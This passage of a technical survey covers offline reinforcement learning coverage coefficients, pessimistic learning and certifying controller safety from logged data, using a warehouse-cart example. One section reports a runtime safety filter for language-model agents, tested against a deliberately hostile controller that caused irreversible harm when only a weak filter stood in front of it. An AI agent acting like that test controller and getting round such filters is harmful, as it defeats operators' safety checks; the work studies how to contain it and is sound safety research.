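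An infinite C can still matter little in practice. C is infinite even if the new controller takes an unlogged action in only one run in a thousand. Engineers can count all such runs as collisions, as an interval MDP does automatically, and this adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the estimated collision risk.

A finite coefficient can also be useless in practice. If the logging policy chooses "go" once in 100,000 crossings, C is 100,000 for "always go", and a log of 10,000 crossings has a 90% chance of containing no "go" decisions.

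### Covering every policy, the best policy or a given policy

Engineers who want to verify one finished controller need that controller's coefficient. Research on learning from logs has mostly used two others. The all-policy coefficient is the largest value of C over all possible policies, and the single-policy coefficient, C*, is the value for an optimal policy. If the cart's only aim is to avoid collisions, the optimal policy is "always wait" and C* is 1.02, compared with an all-policy coefficient of 50.

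*Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) uses a choice between two actions to show why the all-policy condition is unreasonably strong. The logging policy usually takes the good action, so a good policy should be easy to find. But the condition also requires data on policies that take the bad action, and the coefficient for those policies can be very large.

Long tasks may have no log that satisfies the all-policy condition. In *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Jiang (2019) consider a tree in which every sequence of actions leads to a different end point. With two actions per step and 20 steps, the tree has 1,048,576 end points. However the data are distributed, at least one end point makes up no more than 1/1,048,576 of the data, and some policy reaches that end point every time. The all-policy coefficient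 is therefore above one million even for the best possible log. Chen and Jiang prove that no algorithm can learn all such problems from an amount of data that grows only polynomially with the horizon.

Logs cover a new controller much more easily when many paths lead back to the same states. The cart reaches the next crossing whether it waited or went at the last one, so its ratio stays near 50 at each step, whereas the ratio for a whole run of 20 "go" decisions would be 50^20. Chen and Jiang give a broader example, in which a robot sees high-dimensional images but the environment has only a few hidden states. In that case, there is always some data distribution for which the all-policy coefficient is at most the number of hidden states times the number of actions.

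### Other ways to measure coverage

The coefficient C is the largest density ratio over all state-action pairs, and it treats each pair as unrelated to the others. This works for small models, but in a continuous state space the ratio easily becomes infinite. *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (Uehara and Sun, 2021) presents several alternatives that can stay finite.

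**Mean-square ratio.** This version is the square root of the average of (d/μ)² over the log. Its square equals the average of d/μ along the new controller's runs, so a very high ratio adds little to the coefficient if the controller rarely encounters it. For example, let x be the cart's distance from a pedestrian at each decision, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The new controller decides at all distances equally often, but the logged decisions have density 1.5√x, which falls to zero at x = 0. The ratio is therefore 1/(1.5√x), which grows without limit as x approaches zero. Its mean square over the log is only 4/3, so the coefficient is about 1.15.

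The model can be dangerously wrong at the shortest distances with almost no effect on the mean squared error over the log, because the log has almost no data there. The guarantee holds for the average run, so engineers who need a guarantee for each distance can't use this coefficient.

**Feature-based ratio.** Suppose the log contains only empty and fully loaded carts, in equal numbers, and the new controller will drive half-loaded ones. The density ratio is infinite. If engineers know that transition probabilities change linearly with the load, the data from the two extremes determine the probabilities in between. They describe each cart by a feature vector φ = (1 − w, w), where w is the load as a fraction of the maximum. The coefficient, called the relative condition number, is the largest value over all directions x of

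(xᵀ Σ_new x)/(xᵀ Σ_log x),

where Σ is the average of φφᵀ under the new controller or over the log. In this example it is 1, so the log is as informative as if every entry came from a half-loaded cart. At one and a half times the maximum load it would be 5, because extrapolation magnifies errors. The coefficient takes linearity as given. If a half-empty tank sloshes and makes the cart harder to stop, neither the coefficient nor the log would reveal it.

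**Model-error ratio.** For each model that engineers consider possible, Uehara and Sun divide its mean squared error under the new controller by its mean squared error over the log. The largest of these ratios is C†. A high value means that at least one model fits the logged situations well but is wrong in situations the new controller reaches.

Suppose the engineers know from the brake design that going is exactly ten times as risky as waiting, but don't know either risk. The error in the estimated risk of going is then always ten times the error in the estimated risk of waiting. If the log contains only waiting, the density ratio for "always go" is infinite, but C† is 10², or 100. With the original log, in which 2% of entries record going, the density ratio is 50 and C† is about 34. C† is never larger than the density ratio, and the two are equal when the candidates include every possible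 set of transition probabilities. C† is smaller in these examples only because the engineers know the ratio between the risks, so the guarantee no longer applies if going is really 20 times as risky as waiting.

### From all policies to one policy

Concentrability was introduced to analyze algorithms that approximate values in large state spaces. *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration* (Munos and Szepesvári, 2008) studies value iteration with a fitted function, such as a neural network, in place of the table of values. It assumes a simulator that can start from any state, so μ is a sampling distribution chosen by the researcher rather than the record of an old policy.

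Their stronger condition limits the density of the next state, after any state and action, to a fixed multiple of μ. This excludes fully or partly deterministic systems. If a cart's position and action determine its next position exactly, all the probability falls on one point, and no multiple of a smooth μ can bound it. For their weaker condition, let c(m) be the largest ratio of the state distribution after m steps to μ, under any sequence of policies. The condition requires the average of c(m) over m to be finite, with weights (1 − γ)²mγ^(m−1), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the average is finite if c(m) grows by less than about 1% per step in the long run.

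The coefficient in this theory also scales an error that more data can't remove. This error arises when the chosen class of functions can't represent the result of a value-iteration step. The bound multiplies it by a root of the coefficient and by 2γ/(1 − γ)², which is 19,800 when γ = 0.99.

Chen and Jiang simplified the condition to the all-policy density ratio and showed that the required sample size grows linearly with it. Their result for fitted values requires "completeness", which means that applying a step of value iteration to any function in the class gives another function in the class. Enlarging the class can destroy this property. If the algorithm learns a model instead, the true model only has to be among the candidates.

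### Pessimism

An algorithm can manage without coverage of every policy if it distrusts choices that the log covers poorly. In terms of risk, it computes an upper bound U for every controller from the data and chooses the controller with the lowest U. Let R be the true risk, π̂ the chosen controller and π* the safest one. If the bounds hold for all controllers at once, then

R(π̂) ≤ U(π̂) ≤ U(π*).

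The first step holds because U is an upper bound, and the second because the algorithm chose the controller with the lowest U. The chosen controller's risk therefore exceeds the lowest achievable risk by at most U(π*) − R(π*), which depends only on how well the log covers the safest controller. Poor coverage of other controllers raises their bounds and makes the algorithm less likely to choose them.

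The cart's engineers make a pessimistic choice when they prefer waiting to going because waiting has the lower upper bound. Having little data about going doesn't affect the guarantee for waiting, but a controller that goes might have been better.

Uehara and Sun apply this argument to rewards, using the lowest value any plausible model gives a policy. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, instead run value iteration with a lower confidence bound for each choice. They list other methods with the same purpose, such as lowering the estimated value of unlogged actions or keeping the new policy close to the logging policy. In earlier experiments, methods that stay close to the logging policy did better on data from near-experts, while methods that learn a model did better on randomly collected data.

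Rashidinejad and colleagues wanted one method for both kinds of data. When C* is 1, the logging policy is itself optimal and the algorithm only has to imitate it. In problems where actions don't affect later states, their algorithm's loss is proportional to S/N + √(S(C* − 1)/N), where S is the number of states and N the number of log entries. With 100 states and a permitted loss of 0.01, the algorithm needs about 10,000 entries if C* is 1 and about a million if C* is 2, ignoring constants and logarithms. The researchers prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate when there are at least two states.

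With a single state, the pessimistic method isn't always the best. If C* is below 2, the best action makes up more than half of the log, and choosing the most frequent action fails with a probability that shrinks exponentially as the log grows. But someone who knows only the log can't tell whether C* is below 2.

Yin, Bai and Wang (2021), in *Near-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning via Double Variance Reduction*, also require coverage of only one optimal policy, but measure it by d_m, the smallest positive occupancy of any pair under the logging policy. Since no occupancy is greater than 1, C is at most 1/d_m for any policy that visits only logged pairs, but it can be far smaller. For the cart's two actions, 1/d_m is about 50, but C for "always wait" is 1.02.

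The following table gives the number of log entries needed to come within ε of the target policy's total discounted reward, for rewards between 0 and 1. It leaves out constants and most logarithms. F is the set of candidate value functions and M the set of candidate models.

| Result | What the log must cover | Entries needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and Jiang | Every policy | C_all · ln\|F\| / ((1 − γ)⁶ε²) |
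| Rashidinejad and colleagues | One optimal policy | S · C* / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²) |
| Yin and colleagues | One optimal policy | 1 / ((1 − γ)³d_m ε²) |
| Uehara and Sun | The policy to be matched | C† · ln\|M\| / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²) |

Uehara and Sun's result holds for all target policies at once, including those that use the whole history of a run. Even if the log doesn't cover an optimal policy, their algorithm does nearly as well as the best policy that the log covers well.

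Another way to limit poor coverage is to penalize the new policy for departing from a reference policy. Hao and colleagues analyse a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. The optimal policy under this penalty takes an action with positive probability exactly when the reference policy does, so its coefficient is finite if the reference policy produced the log. The data needed to come within ε of this optimal policy grow with 1/ε instead of 1/ε², but the policy may be worse than the best one without the penalty. Without pessimism, their bound contains the factor e^(ηH(H+1)), where H is the horizon and a larger η means a weaker penalty. With η = 1 and H = 10, this factor is about 6 × 10⁴⁷. Adding pessimism removes it.

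### When a small coefficient is not enough

Many practical algorithms learn Q\*, the function that gives the best total reward obtainable after each state-action pair. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) prove in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* that some learning problems remain hard even when the log covers an optimal policy well and the candidate functions include Q\* and satisfy completeness.

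In their example, the first action leads through one of many intermediate states to place A or place B. At B, the logged action is the right one. At A, the right action is one of two that the log doesn't contain. The learner must find out which first action leads to B, but the log consists of separate transitions. One entry shows that the first action led to intermediate state w, and only another entry can show where w leads. Because there are many intermediate states, the log rarely contains both entries for the same w. The candidate functions don't help, because they give every intermediate state the same value.

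The only other clue is a difference of Δ between the average immediate rewards of the two first actions. The learner needs at least on the order of (1/ε) · min(√S, 1/Δ²) entries. With 10¹² states and Δ = 0.001, the min term is one million, even though the coefficient is at most 2 and there are only four candidate functions. This is consistent with Uehara and Sun's result because ln|M| grows in proportion to S, given the many ways to divide the intermediate states between A and B.

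Liu and colleagues split the loss into an estimation error for Q* and a "decision complexity", which measures how hard it is to choose a policy that does well for every function consistent with the data. A clear gap in value between the best action and the next best is one condition that limits the decision complexity.

The log may also record too little about each run. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) studies logs that contain every state and action but only one score for the whole run. If the goal is a high total reward, the number of runs needed grows with H⁴C/ε², a factor of H more than when every step is scored. If a run succeeds only when every step succeeds, any method may need on the order of 2^H runs, even with a constant coefficient and deterministic transitions.

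This second case resembles a safety requirement. Suppose a run has 20 steps, with one safe and one unsafe action at each, and the logging policy chooses between them at random. The safe controller has a coefficient of 2, because the log contains each safe action half the time. But only about one run in a million is safe throughout, and the rest are all labeled "failed". The cart's log avoids this problem because it records the crossing where each collision happened, but accident reports that cover a whole shift might not include that detail.

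### Averaging over plausible models

Pessimism can reduce reward when the log comes from a poor policy. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) considers a choice between two actions. The log contains only one of them, which gives a reward half the time. An algorithm with a large enough penalty for uncertainty always chooses the logged action, however good the other might be. A Bayesian algorithm starts with a probability for each plausible model and maximises the average reward over them. It tries the unlogged action a few times after deployment and keeps using it if it turns out better. Over 100 steps, the Bayesian algorithm collected slightly less reward than the pessimistic one when the unlogged action was worse, and clearly more when it was better.

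Ni and colleagues explain the difference with two coverage ratios. The ratio for worst-case planning can grow without limit, while averaging over models keeps the Bayesian ratio bounded. Their practical algorithm was competitive with leading cautious methods on 33 benchmark datasets and beat the previous best results on seven.

The bounded ratio adds no information to the log. If the log contains no instances of going, the estimate of the average risk of going depends entirely on the prior. A uniform prior puts it at 50%, while a prior centred on 1% puts it at 1%. The Bayesian algorithm also learns by trying the unlogged action in the real system. On a walkway, this exposes pedestrians to an unknown risk.

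### Estimating coverage from a log

Engineers can estimate μ by counting, but the new controller's occupancy depends on transition probabilities they don't know. They can estimate it by running the controller in the plug-in model, but this can fail where coverage is worst. Suppose an action leaves the cart stuck across the walkway 1% of the time, and the new controller would then reverse, which nobody has ever logged. If the log contains 100 uses of the first action, there is a 37% chance that the cart never got stuck. The plug-in model then gives the stuck state an occupancy of zero, so the estimated coefficient can be small when the true one is infinite.

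Using an interval MDP avoids this mistake. Engineers can treat each pair as a target and use robust value iteration to compute the highest probability of visiting it that the data allow. Dividing this probability by a lower confidence limit for μ gives an upper bound on the ratio. For "always go", the lower 95% limit for the share of goes is 1.77%, so the coefficient is at most about 56. The method needs a complete list of possible states, and in large models the intervals may be so wide that the bound indicates poor coverage for almost any controller.

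The quantity d_m is easier to estimate. Yin and colleagues show that about 1/d_m logged runs, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to estimate it to within a constant factor. But d_m is a minimum over only the pairs that the logging policy visits. If the old cart always waited, d_m would be close to 1 even though the logs wouldn't cover a controller that always goes.

For larger systems, Steier recommends estimating density ratios or leverage scores before deployment. If coverage is poor, engineers should report an interval for the new policy's value and delay deployment until they have more data. A classifier trained to distinguish logged pairs from pairs that the new controller produces in a simulator can estimate density ratios, but the simulator's errors about where the controller goes carry over to the estimates. With 10,000 log entries, the classifier also cannot distinguish a pair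 that the logging policy visits once in a million steps from one that it never visits.

A leverage score measures how far a case is from the logged cases on chosen features. For the half-loaded cart, 10,000 entries split between empty and full carts give a score of about 1/10,000, the same as if all the entries came from half-loaded carts. The score is misleading if the features leave out something important, such as a wet floor, or if the relationship is not linear as assumed.

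Disagreement among several models trained on the same log is another common warning sign of poor coverage. In the two-action example of Ni and colleagues, disagreement was about ten times as large for the unlogged action as for the logged one. Models with the same design and data can still make the same wrong prediction, so low disagreement doesn't establish coverage.

All of these diagnostics compare only the states and actions that the log records, so they can't detect the problem with the human driver who went only when the walkway was empty. If that driver's log had the same share of "go" actions, the coefficient for "always go" would still be 50.

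## Why does certification need more coverage than learning?

An algorithm can learn a good controller from a log that covers little besides what that controller would do. Proving that the controller is good usually takes more data, because the proof has to rule out every model that fits the log but under which the controller would be a bad choice. How much more data is needed depends on what the engineers want to prove.

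### Finding a good controller and knowing that it is good

*Leveraging Offline Data in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker and Pacchiano, 2022) distinguishes verifiable from unverifiable learning. In every MDP it might face, a verifiable algorithm must eventually stop and return a policy whose value is, with probability at least 1 − δ, within ε of the best possible. An unverifiable algorithm also reaches such a policy, but nobody can tell from its data when it has done so. Most guarantees for pessimistic algorithms, which choose the policy with the best worst-case value, are unverifiable.

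Their example is a bandit, a problem in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses among several actions, called arms, and the state never changes. Arm 1 has a mean reward of 1, and every other arm has a mean of 1 − 3ε. The log contains many samples of arm 1 and none of the others. A pessimistic algorithm picks arm 1, because an arm without data has the lowest lower bound. This is the right choice, and the log covers it perfectly.

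If arm 2 had a mean of 1 + 3ε instead, the log would look the same and the algorithm would still pick arm 1, which would now be 3ε worse than the best. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) shows that, for bandits, pessimism limits the loss to the uncertainty about the best arm. This guarantee doesn't help here, because without data on the other arms nobody knows which arm is best.

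A verifiable algorithm has to be right in both cases, so it needs new data. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano prove that it must collect at least on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² more samples of every other arm. It has to tell whether an arm's mean is 1 − 3ε or just above 1 + ε, because in the second case arm 1 is no longer within ε of the best. The number of samples needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of that difference. With ε and δ both at 0.05, this is about 1,200 samples per arm, or nearly 11,000 in total for a ten-armed bandit, ignoring constants.

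This result assumes that another arm could have a mean above 1. If 1 were known to be the highest possible reward, the data on arm 1 would be enough to prove that it is the best. Risk has such a limit, because it can't be below zero. If the cart's engineers divide the 5% error between waiting and going, the upper bound for "always wait" over 20 crossings is 3.7%. Its risk is therefore within 3.7 percentage points of the safest controller's, however safe going may be. But speed also matters in a warehouse, and proving that no faster controller is safe enough requires data on going.

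The distinction between learning and certification comes from *The True Sample Complexity of Identifying Good Arms* (Katz-Samuels and Jamieson, 2019). If m of n arms are good, an algorithm that tries about n/m arms at random has a fair chance of including a good one, but proving that an arm is good requires samples of all n. The paper's experiment used reader ratings of 9,061 captions from a *New Yorker* cartoon contest. A standard algorithm needed several million samples to certify a caption as within about 0.32 of the best, on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper's own algorithm, which never certifies anything, settled on good captions several orders of magnitude sooner than the standard one did.

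In an MDP, the equivalent of sampling every arm is visiting every state-action pair a minimum number of times. *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning* (Tirinzoni, Al-Marjani and Kaufmann, 2022) explains that policies chosen for their high reward can be very poor at reaching some of these pairs. A log from a successful controller can likewise cover some pairs poorly.

### How well must the log cover the alternatives?

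Wagenmaker and Pacchiano also give a condition under which a log is enough for verifiable learning without any new data. Let N_t(s,a) be the number of log entries for a state-action pair at step t, d_t(s,a) the occupancy of that pair under a policy π, V(π) the policy's value and V* the best possible value. For a model with finitely many states and actions, the condition is

Σ_(s,a) d_t(s,a)²/N_t(s,a) ≤ max((V* − V(π))², ε²)/β,

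at every step and for every policy in a class large enough to contain a near-optimal one. The number β grows with the size of the model, the horizon and log(1/δ).

The left side measures the uncertainty about π, which is large if π often visits pairs with few log entries. The right side is the largest uncertainty for which the proof still holds. A rough estimate is enough to rule out a policy that is far worse than the best. If a policy's value is 10ε below the best, ruling it out takes 1% of the data needed for a near-optimal policy.

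For the bandit, the condition requires β/ε² samples of arm 1 and a ninth as many of every other arm. This is still much weaker than requiring equally good coverage of all policies. The theorem also requires a minimum amount of data on every pair, but Wagenmaker and Pacchiano believe that a better proof could remove this requirement.

They prove a similar result for engineers who already have a controller, can collect more data, and want to check whether the controller is near-optimal. A very bad controller takes less data to identify, because the estimate can be off by about as much as the controller falls short of optimal.

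### Three claims and the rows they depend on

A safety case often has to show that the risk is below some limit, either for one controller or for any controller that someone might install later. It rarely has to show that a controller is the best available.

| Claim | Rows that the data must cover | Rows in the cart example |
|---|---|---|
| This controller is near-optimal | Its own rows and those of its competitors | Waiting and going |
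| This controller's risk is below a threshold | The rows it may reach | Only waiting, for "always wait" |
| The risk of every controller behind a filter is below a threshold | All rows reachable through permitted actions | Waiting and going, if the filter permits both |

Pessimistic learning supports the claim that one controller's risk is below a threshold, even when it can't support the first claim. The upper bound on the chosen controller's risk is a certificate if the bounds hold for all candidates at once. The cart's engineers can certify a risk of at most 3.7% for "always wait" without knowing whether a better controller exists.

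Bourigault and Bourigault (2026), in *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification*, calculate how much data such a claim needs when each run consists of one decision. Let W be the candidate's concentrability coefficient, u the permitted failure rate, and γ the margin by which the true rate is below it. With K candidates, the log needs on the order of

W · u · log(K/δ)/γ²

entries. For a class of problems with rarely logged actions, they prove that no method can do better by more than a constant factor.

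For "always go", W is 50. Suppose the permitted risk is 2% per crossing, the true risk is 1% and there are two candidates. The formula then gives a required log length of about 37,000 entries, of which about 740 would record going. If the true risk were 1.9%, the margin would be a tenth as large and the log would have to be almost 100 times as long. In practice, a cart that is only just safe enough may therefore never get a certificate. Bourigault and Bourigault stress that an inconclusive result doesn't show that a policy is unsafe.

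The log also has to show which action preceded each failure. Some summaries record the action for every success but only the total number of failures. In the same class of problems, this raises the required log size by a factor of about (1 − u)/u, which is 49 when the permitted failure rate u is 2%. Storing how often the logging policy took each action is enough to avoid this increase, because subtracting an action's successes from its count gives its failures.

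A filter, or shield, permits only certain actions in each state. If a proof shows that every controller that obeys the filter is safe enough, engineers can replace the controller without a new proof. But the data for that proof must cover whatever the most dangerous permitted controller would do.

Some shields give a weaker guarantee than this. The shield of Galesloot and colleagues permits an action if the worst-case risk stays below a threshold when the controller acts as safely as possible afterward. It ignores the risks that the controller has already taken. Suppose the cart's threshold is 10%. Going once and then waiting 19 times has a risk of at most 5.3%, so a shield of this type would permit going at the first crossing and, by the same reasoning, at every later one. A controller that went every time would have an upper bound of 30.8% on its risk and a true risk of 18.2%.

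### A certificate from passive logs

In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Baheri and Wei (2026) construct a single certificate that covers every controller behind a filter. They designed it for language-model agents, which their operators replace every few months. The logs are passive, meaning the engineers had no control over which actions the logging policy took.

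The engineers describe the agent's situation with a short list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether it has permission to change files. Each combination of answers is a state. The filter lists the permitted actions in each state and always includes stopping, which counts as safe. The controller may use its whole history and randomness to choose actions, as long as it takes only permitted ones.

The certificate comes from robust value iteration with one change: in each state, the calculation uses the permitted action with the highest risk. If C(s,a) is the confidence set for a row, the bound for k steps is

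V_k(s) = max over permitted a, max over p in C(s,a), of Σ_s' p(s') · V_(k−1)(s').

With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the logs, V_k(s) is an upper bound on the true risk of every controller behind the filter. This assumes the transition probabilities don't depend on which controller is acting. The confidence sets hold for all rows at once, so the engineers can use the same logs to choose the filter and to certify it.

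**Sample budgets.** The usual confidence sets assume a fixed number of samples, but in a passive log the number of visits to a row can depend on the outcomes of earlier visits. Suppose a driver goes at every crossing until the first collision and never goes again. The recorded collision frequency is then 1 divided by the number of times the driver went. If the true risk is 1% each time, the recorded frequency averages 4.7%.

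Baheri and Wei avoid the problem by fixing a sample budget for each row before looking at the data. If the budget is 500, the estimate uses the row's first 500 samples and discards the rest. This works because we can treat each row's outcomes as a list written in advance, with the first visit getting the first outcome and so on. Earlier events can affect how many of the listed outcomes the log contains, but they can't change the list. The first 500 outcomes are therefore an ordinary sample of 500, and the usual confidence set is valid if the log contains all of them.

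Choosing the budget after seeing the counts would bring the dependence back. For logs that already exist, Baheri and Wei recommend a confidence sequence or a separate set of data for the certificate.

If a row has fewer samples than its budget, its confidence set contains every possible distribution over next states, so the shortfall can make the bound too high but never invalid. The engineers still have to list the possible next states for each action, and the bound is invalid if they leave one out. Including impossible states only loosens the bound.

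In the worst case for such a row, all the probability falls on the most dangerous state in its list. An untried action can still be permitted if none of its possible next states is dangerous. The logs therefore have to cover the ordinary actions that the filter should permit near a hazard, but they don't have to contain any accidents.

*The Certification Exponent* (Wang, 2026) studies certificates, which are proofs from logged data that a new policy is better than the logging policy. If the new policy takes actions that the log never contains, it can be certified only if it would still be better when all of those actions earn the lowest possible reward. Of 40 random test problems, 26 failed this condition, although the new policy was in fact better in 18 of those 26. No method with the same limit on false certificates could have reliably certified these 18, however large the log was.

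The certificate also requires that the recorded facts include everything about the past that affects the next state. Suppose two histories with the same recorded facts can have next-state distributions that differ by up to η in L1 distance. Baheri and Wei prove that widening the confidence sets to allow for this raises the bound by at most Tη/2 over T steps. With T = 16 and η = 0.01, the increase is up to 8 percentage points, which could double the certified risks in their experiments.

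They also tested whether the previous state helped to predict the next one. In a simulated file system, they found no such dependence with a complete list of facts. After they removed one necessary fact, they found it in 4 of 7 testable rows. This kind of test can reveal a bad list of facts, but passing it doesn't prove that the list is good, because the test can't check rows that the logs don't cover or detect dependence on older events.

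### Checking the certificate against known risks

Baheri and Wei first used a 7×7 grid in which they knew every transition probability. The central 3×3 block was unsafe, the start and goal were in opposite corners, and each move slipped with probability 0.16. Without a filter, the most dangerous controller reached the unsafe block almost every time.

An algorithm used 12,000 logged episodes to choose a filter with a permitted risk of 0.10 over 16 steps. The certified risk was 0.072. The most dangerous controller behind the filter had an exact risk of 0.009 and reached the unsafe block in 1.0% of 40,000 simulated episodes. The certificate was therefore valid, but the certified risk was about eight times the exact risk. With 120,000 logged episodes for the same filter, the certified risk fell to 0.023.

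A single dataset can't test a 95% guarantee, so they repeated the procedure with 100 independent datasets at each of two log sizes.

| Logged episodes | Datasets with a valid certificate | Average certified risk | Average exact risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 100 of 100 | 0.076 | 0.002 |
| 12,000 | 100 of 100 | 0.074 | 0.008 |

With no failures in 100 datasets, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 3.0%, so the results are consistent with the guarantee. The exact risk was higher with the larger log because better estimates let the algorithm permit more actions. The grid was built to satisfy all the assumptions, so this experiment tested only the statistics, not whether the assumptions hold in a real system.

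In the file-system simulation, the logs contained no examples of the hazard because the agent that produced them was competent and never took either of the two routes to irreversible harm. A filter based on the plug-in model certified zero risk and forbade no actions, and a hostile controller behind it caused harm in all 200 repetitions. The same controller caused no harm behind the robust filter. Baheri and Wei then put the robust filter in front of seven controllers, six of them built on language models, and recorded no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 episodes, although some of these controllers had usually caused harm without it.

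### What thin data cost

A filter can always meet its risk limit by allowing only stopping, so a valid certificate is weak evidence that the machine can still do its job. In the grid, the filter forbade 50.5% of the state-action pairs outside the unsafe block. It would have forbidden only 25.5% if the method could have used every sample instead of discarding those above the budget. About half of the restrictions therefore came from discarding samples, which the proof requires in order to work for passive logs.

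How much a filter forbids also depends on how it treats missing data. In the file-system simulation, a simple rule that forbade every pair with fewer than ten samples was safe, but it ruled out 80.2% of the pairs. The robust filter ruled out 4.2%, because it only had to block the steps that could lead to harm. The competent agent succeeded in 99% of episodes with either filter because it rarely needed the forbidden actions, but a new controller that works differently might need them.

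When there is little data around the task, a policy that is kept safe may be unable to complete it. Galesloot and colleagues tested their shield on Frozen Lake, a benchmark in which an agent crosses a grid with holes in the ice. With small datasets, the shielded policies avoided the holes but didn't reach the goal. Policies trained without the shield didn't reach it either, and they took unsafe actions.

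Some restrictions would remain even with perfect data. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) shows that, in general, no single safe shield permits everything that other safe shields permit. With a 10% limit, a filter could let the cart go at the first four crossings or at the next four, with an upper bound of 9.9% in either case. Letting it go at all eight would raise the bound to 15.6%. Any filter the engineers choose will therefore block some controller that is safe enough.

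Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid this choice with a shield that tracks the remaining risk budget. With each action, the controller allocates the budget to the possible next states, and the shield checks that the allocation is valid under the worst probabilities in the confidence sets. The cart could then go at any four crossings and would have to wait at the others. They prove that their shield admits exactly the policies that are safe under those worst probabilities, so it blocks a safe policy only when the data can't yet show that the policy is safe.

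## Will more data from the same policy help?

When a certificate fails for lack of data, the easiest remedy is to keep the old controller running and record more. This works if the old controller regularly does what the new one will do. If the relevant situations become rarer with every step of a run, collecting enough data can take an infeasible number of runs. If the old controller never takes an action that the new one will take, or if the operator acts on information missing from the log, even unlimited data can't settle whether the guarantee holds.

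### Actions that appear at a steady rate

The cart goes at 2% of crossings, so every 50 new crossings add about one observation of going. Suppose the engineers want a 95% upper bound of 0.1% on the risk of a collision each time the cart goes. If no collision occurs, they need 2,995 observations of going under Carter and Woolson's formula. The log has 200, and collecting the other 2,795 would take about 140,000 new crossings, 14 times as many as the log has now.

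But the true risk of going in this example is 1%, so the chance of 2,995 goes without a collision is less than one in ten trillion. The new data would soon contain collisions, and the bound would settle near 1%. Once collisions appear, the gap between the bound and the true risk shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving the gap takes four times as much data. Reducing it to 0.1 percentage points takes about 27,000 goes, or 1.3 million crossings.

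The same rule applies to learning a whole controller. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2022) proves that a pessimistic method comes within ε of the best total reward with on the order of H⁴SC\*/ε² samples. Here H is the horizon, S is the number of states and C\* is the coverage coefficient of the best policy. No method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. An earlier method reached the same rate only after about H⁹SC\* samples, and H⁹ alone is 512 billion for a horizon of 20 steps.

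As before, the engineers must not stop collecting data as soon as an ordinary interval looks good enough. In an example from Kueffner and colleagues, a suitably chosen stopping rule is certain to produce an interval that excludes the true value.

### Runs that rarely get far enough

Going makes up about 2% of the log entries at every crossing on the cart's route. Coverage decays when a single departure from the new controller's behaviour stops the log from recording the rest of the run.

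Suppose a cart docks in ten stages, with four possible adjustments at each. One adjustment leads to the next stage and the other three abort the attempt. If the old controller chooses at random, it makes all ten correct adjustments once in 4^10 runs, or about once in a million. The new controller always makes the correct ones, and the engineers want to show that the last adjustment damages the dock less than 1% of the time. They need 299 observations without damage, which takes about 314 million logged runs.

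Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021) prove in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* that a better logging policy can't remove this problem in general if it must be chosen before knowing how the system works and stay fixed during data collection. For every such policy, there is a system with S states and A actions in which finding a policy within ε of the best takes at least on the order of A^min(S−1,H)/ε² runs.

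Their proof builds that system from the logging policy. In each state, the action that the policy takes least often has a probability of at most 1/A. Only this action leads to the next state of a chain. Every other action leads to an absorbing state, where the run stays. The last action along the chain earns a noisy reward whose average is either 2ε or −2ε, and all other rewards are zero. The learner has to find out which, because the best policy follows the chain to its end if the average is 2ε and leaves it if the average is −2ε.

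A logged run contains the decisive reward with a probability of at most 1/A^H. Xiao and colleagues show that, if δ is the permitted probability of failure,

A^H · ln(1/(4δ))/(8ε²)

runs are not enough. With four actions, ten steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the accuracy factor is about 20, so even 21 million runs are too few. The chain needs a new state for each step and one absorbing state, so a system with S states has room for at most S − 1 steps. This is why the exponent is the smaller of S − 1 and H.

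Choosing actions uniformly is the best logging policy against such chains. If the policy takes its rarest action only 10% of the time in each state, the factor rises from 4^10 to 10^10. However, the theorem concerns the worst system. If a wrong adjustment only delayed the cart's docking, the last stage would be common in the log.

**Starting from a good policy.** Xiao and colleagues prove that the exponential bound still applies when the old controller already works well. In the chain, the final reward is worth at most 2ε, so a policy that almost never reaches it is still within about 2ε of the best. Getting within ε requires the same information about the final reward as before. A good logging policy helps if the new controller visits mostly the same state-action pairs, but two policies can earn almost the same reward and have very different occupancies. Xiao and colleagues point out that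 promising benchmark results almost always come from data logged by a noisy, nearly optimal policy, a setting they consider unrealistic.

**Sampling any pair directly.** The exponential factor disappears if engineers can put the system in any state and try any action. The ten-step chain has 11 states and 44 state-action pairs. By the same argument, engineers who divide their samples equally among the pairs need at least about 900 samples, compared with 21 million runs. In general, the required number grows in proportion to SAH³/ε², where H is now the effective horizon. Doubling that horizon multiplies the number by eight, whereas doubling the length of the chain squares the exponential factor, 4^10.

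Direct sampling usually requires a simulator, and a simulator built from the old log would have the same gap at the last stage. On a real machine, each run normally has to start from the beginning. But a policy that adapts during data collection can learn to get further.

Xiao and colleagues prove that no finite number of samples is enough for all systems of a given size when the goal is the average reward over an unlimited time. In their example, the end of the chain leads to the decisive reward with probability p and otherwise back to the start. A controller that keeps trying eventually reaches that reward however small p is, but the data required grows in proportion to 1/p.

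### Actions that the old policy never takes

If the old cart always waited, only an assumption that connects going to something in the log can help, however long the log is.

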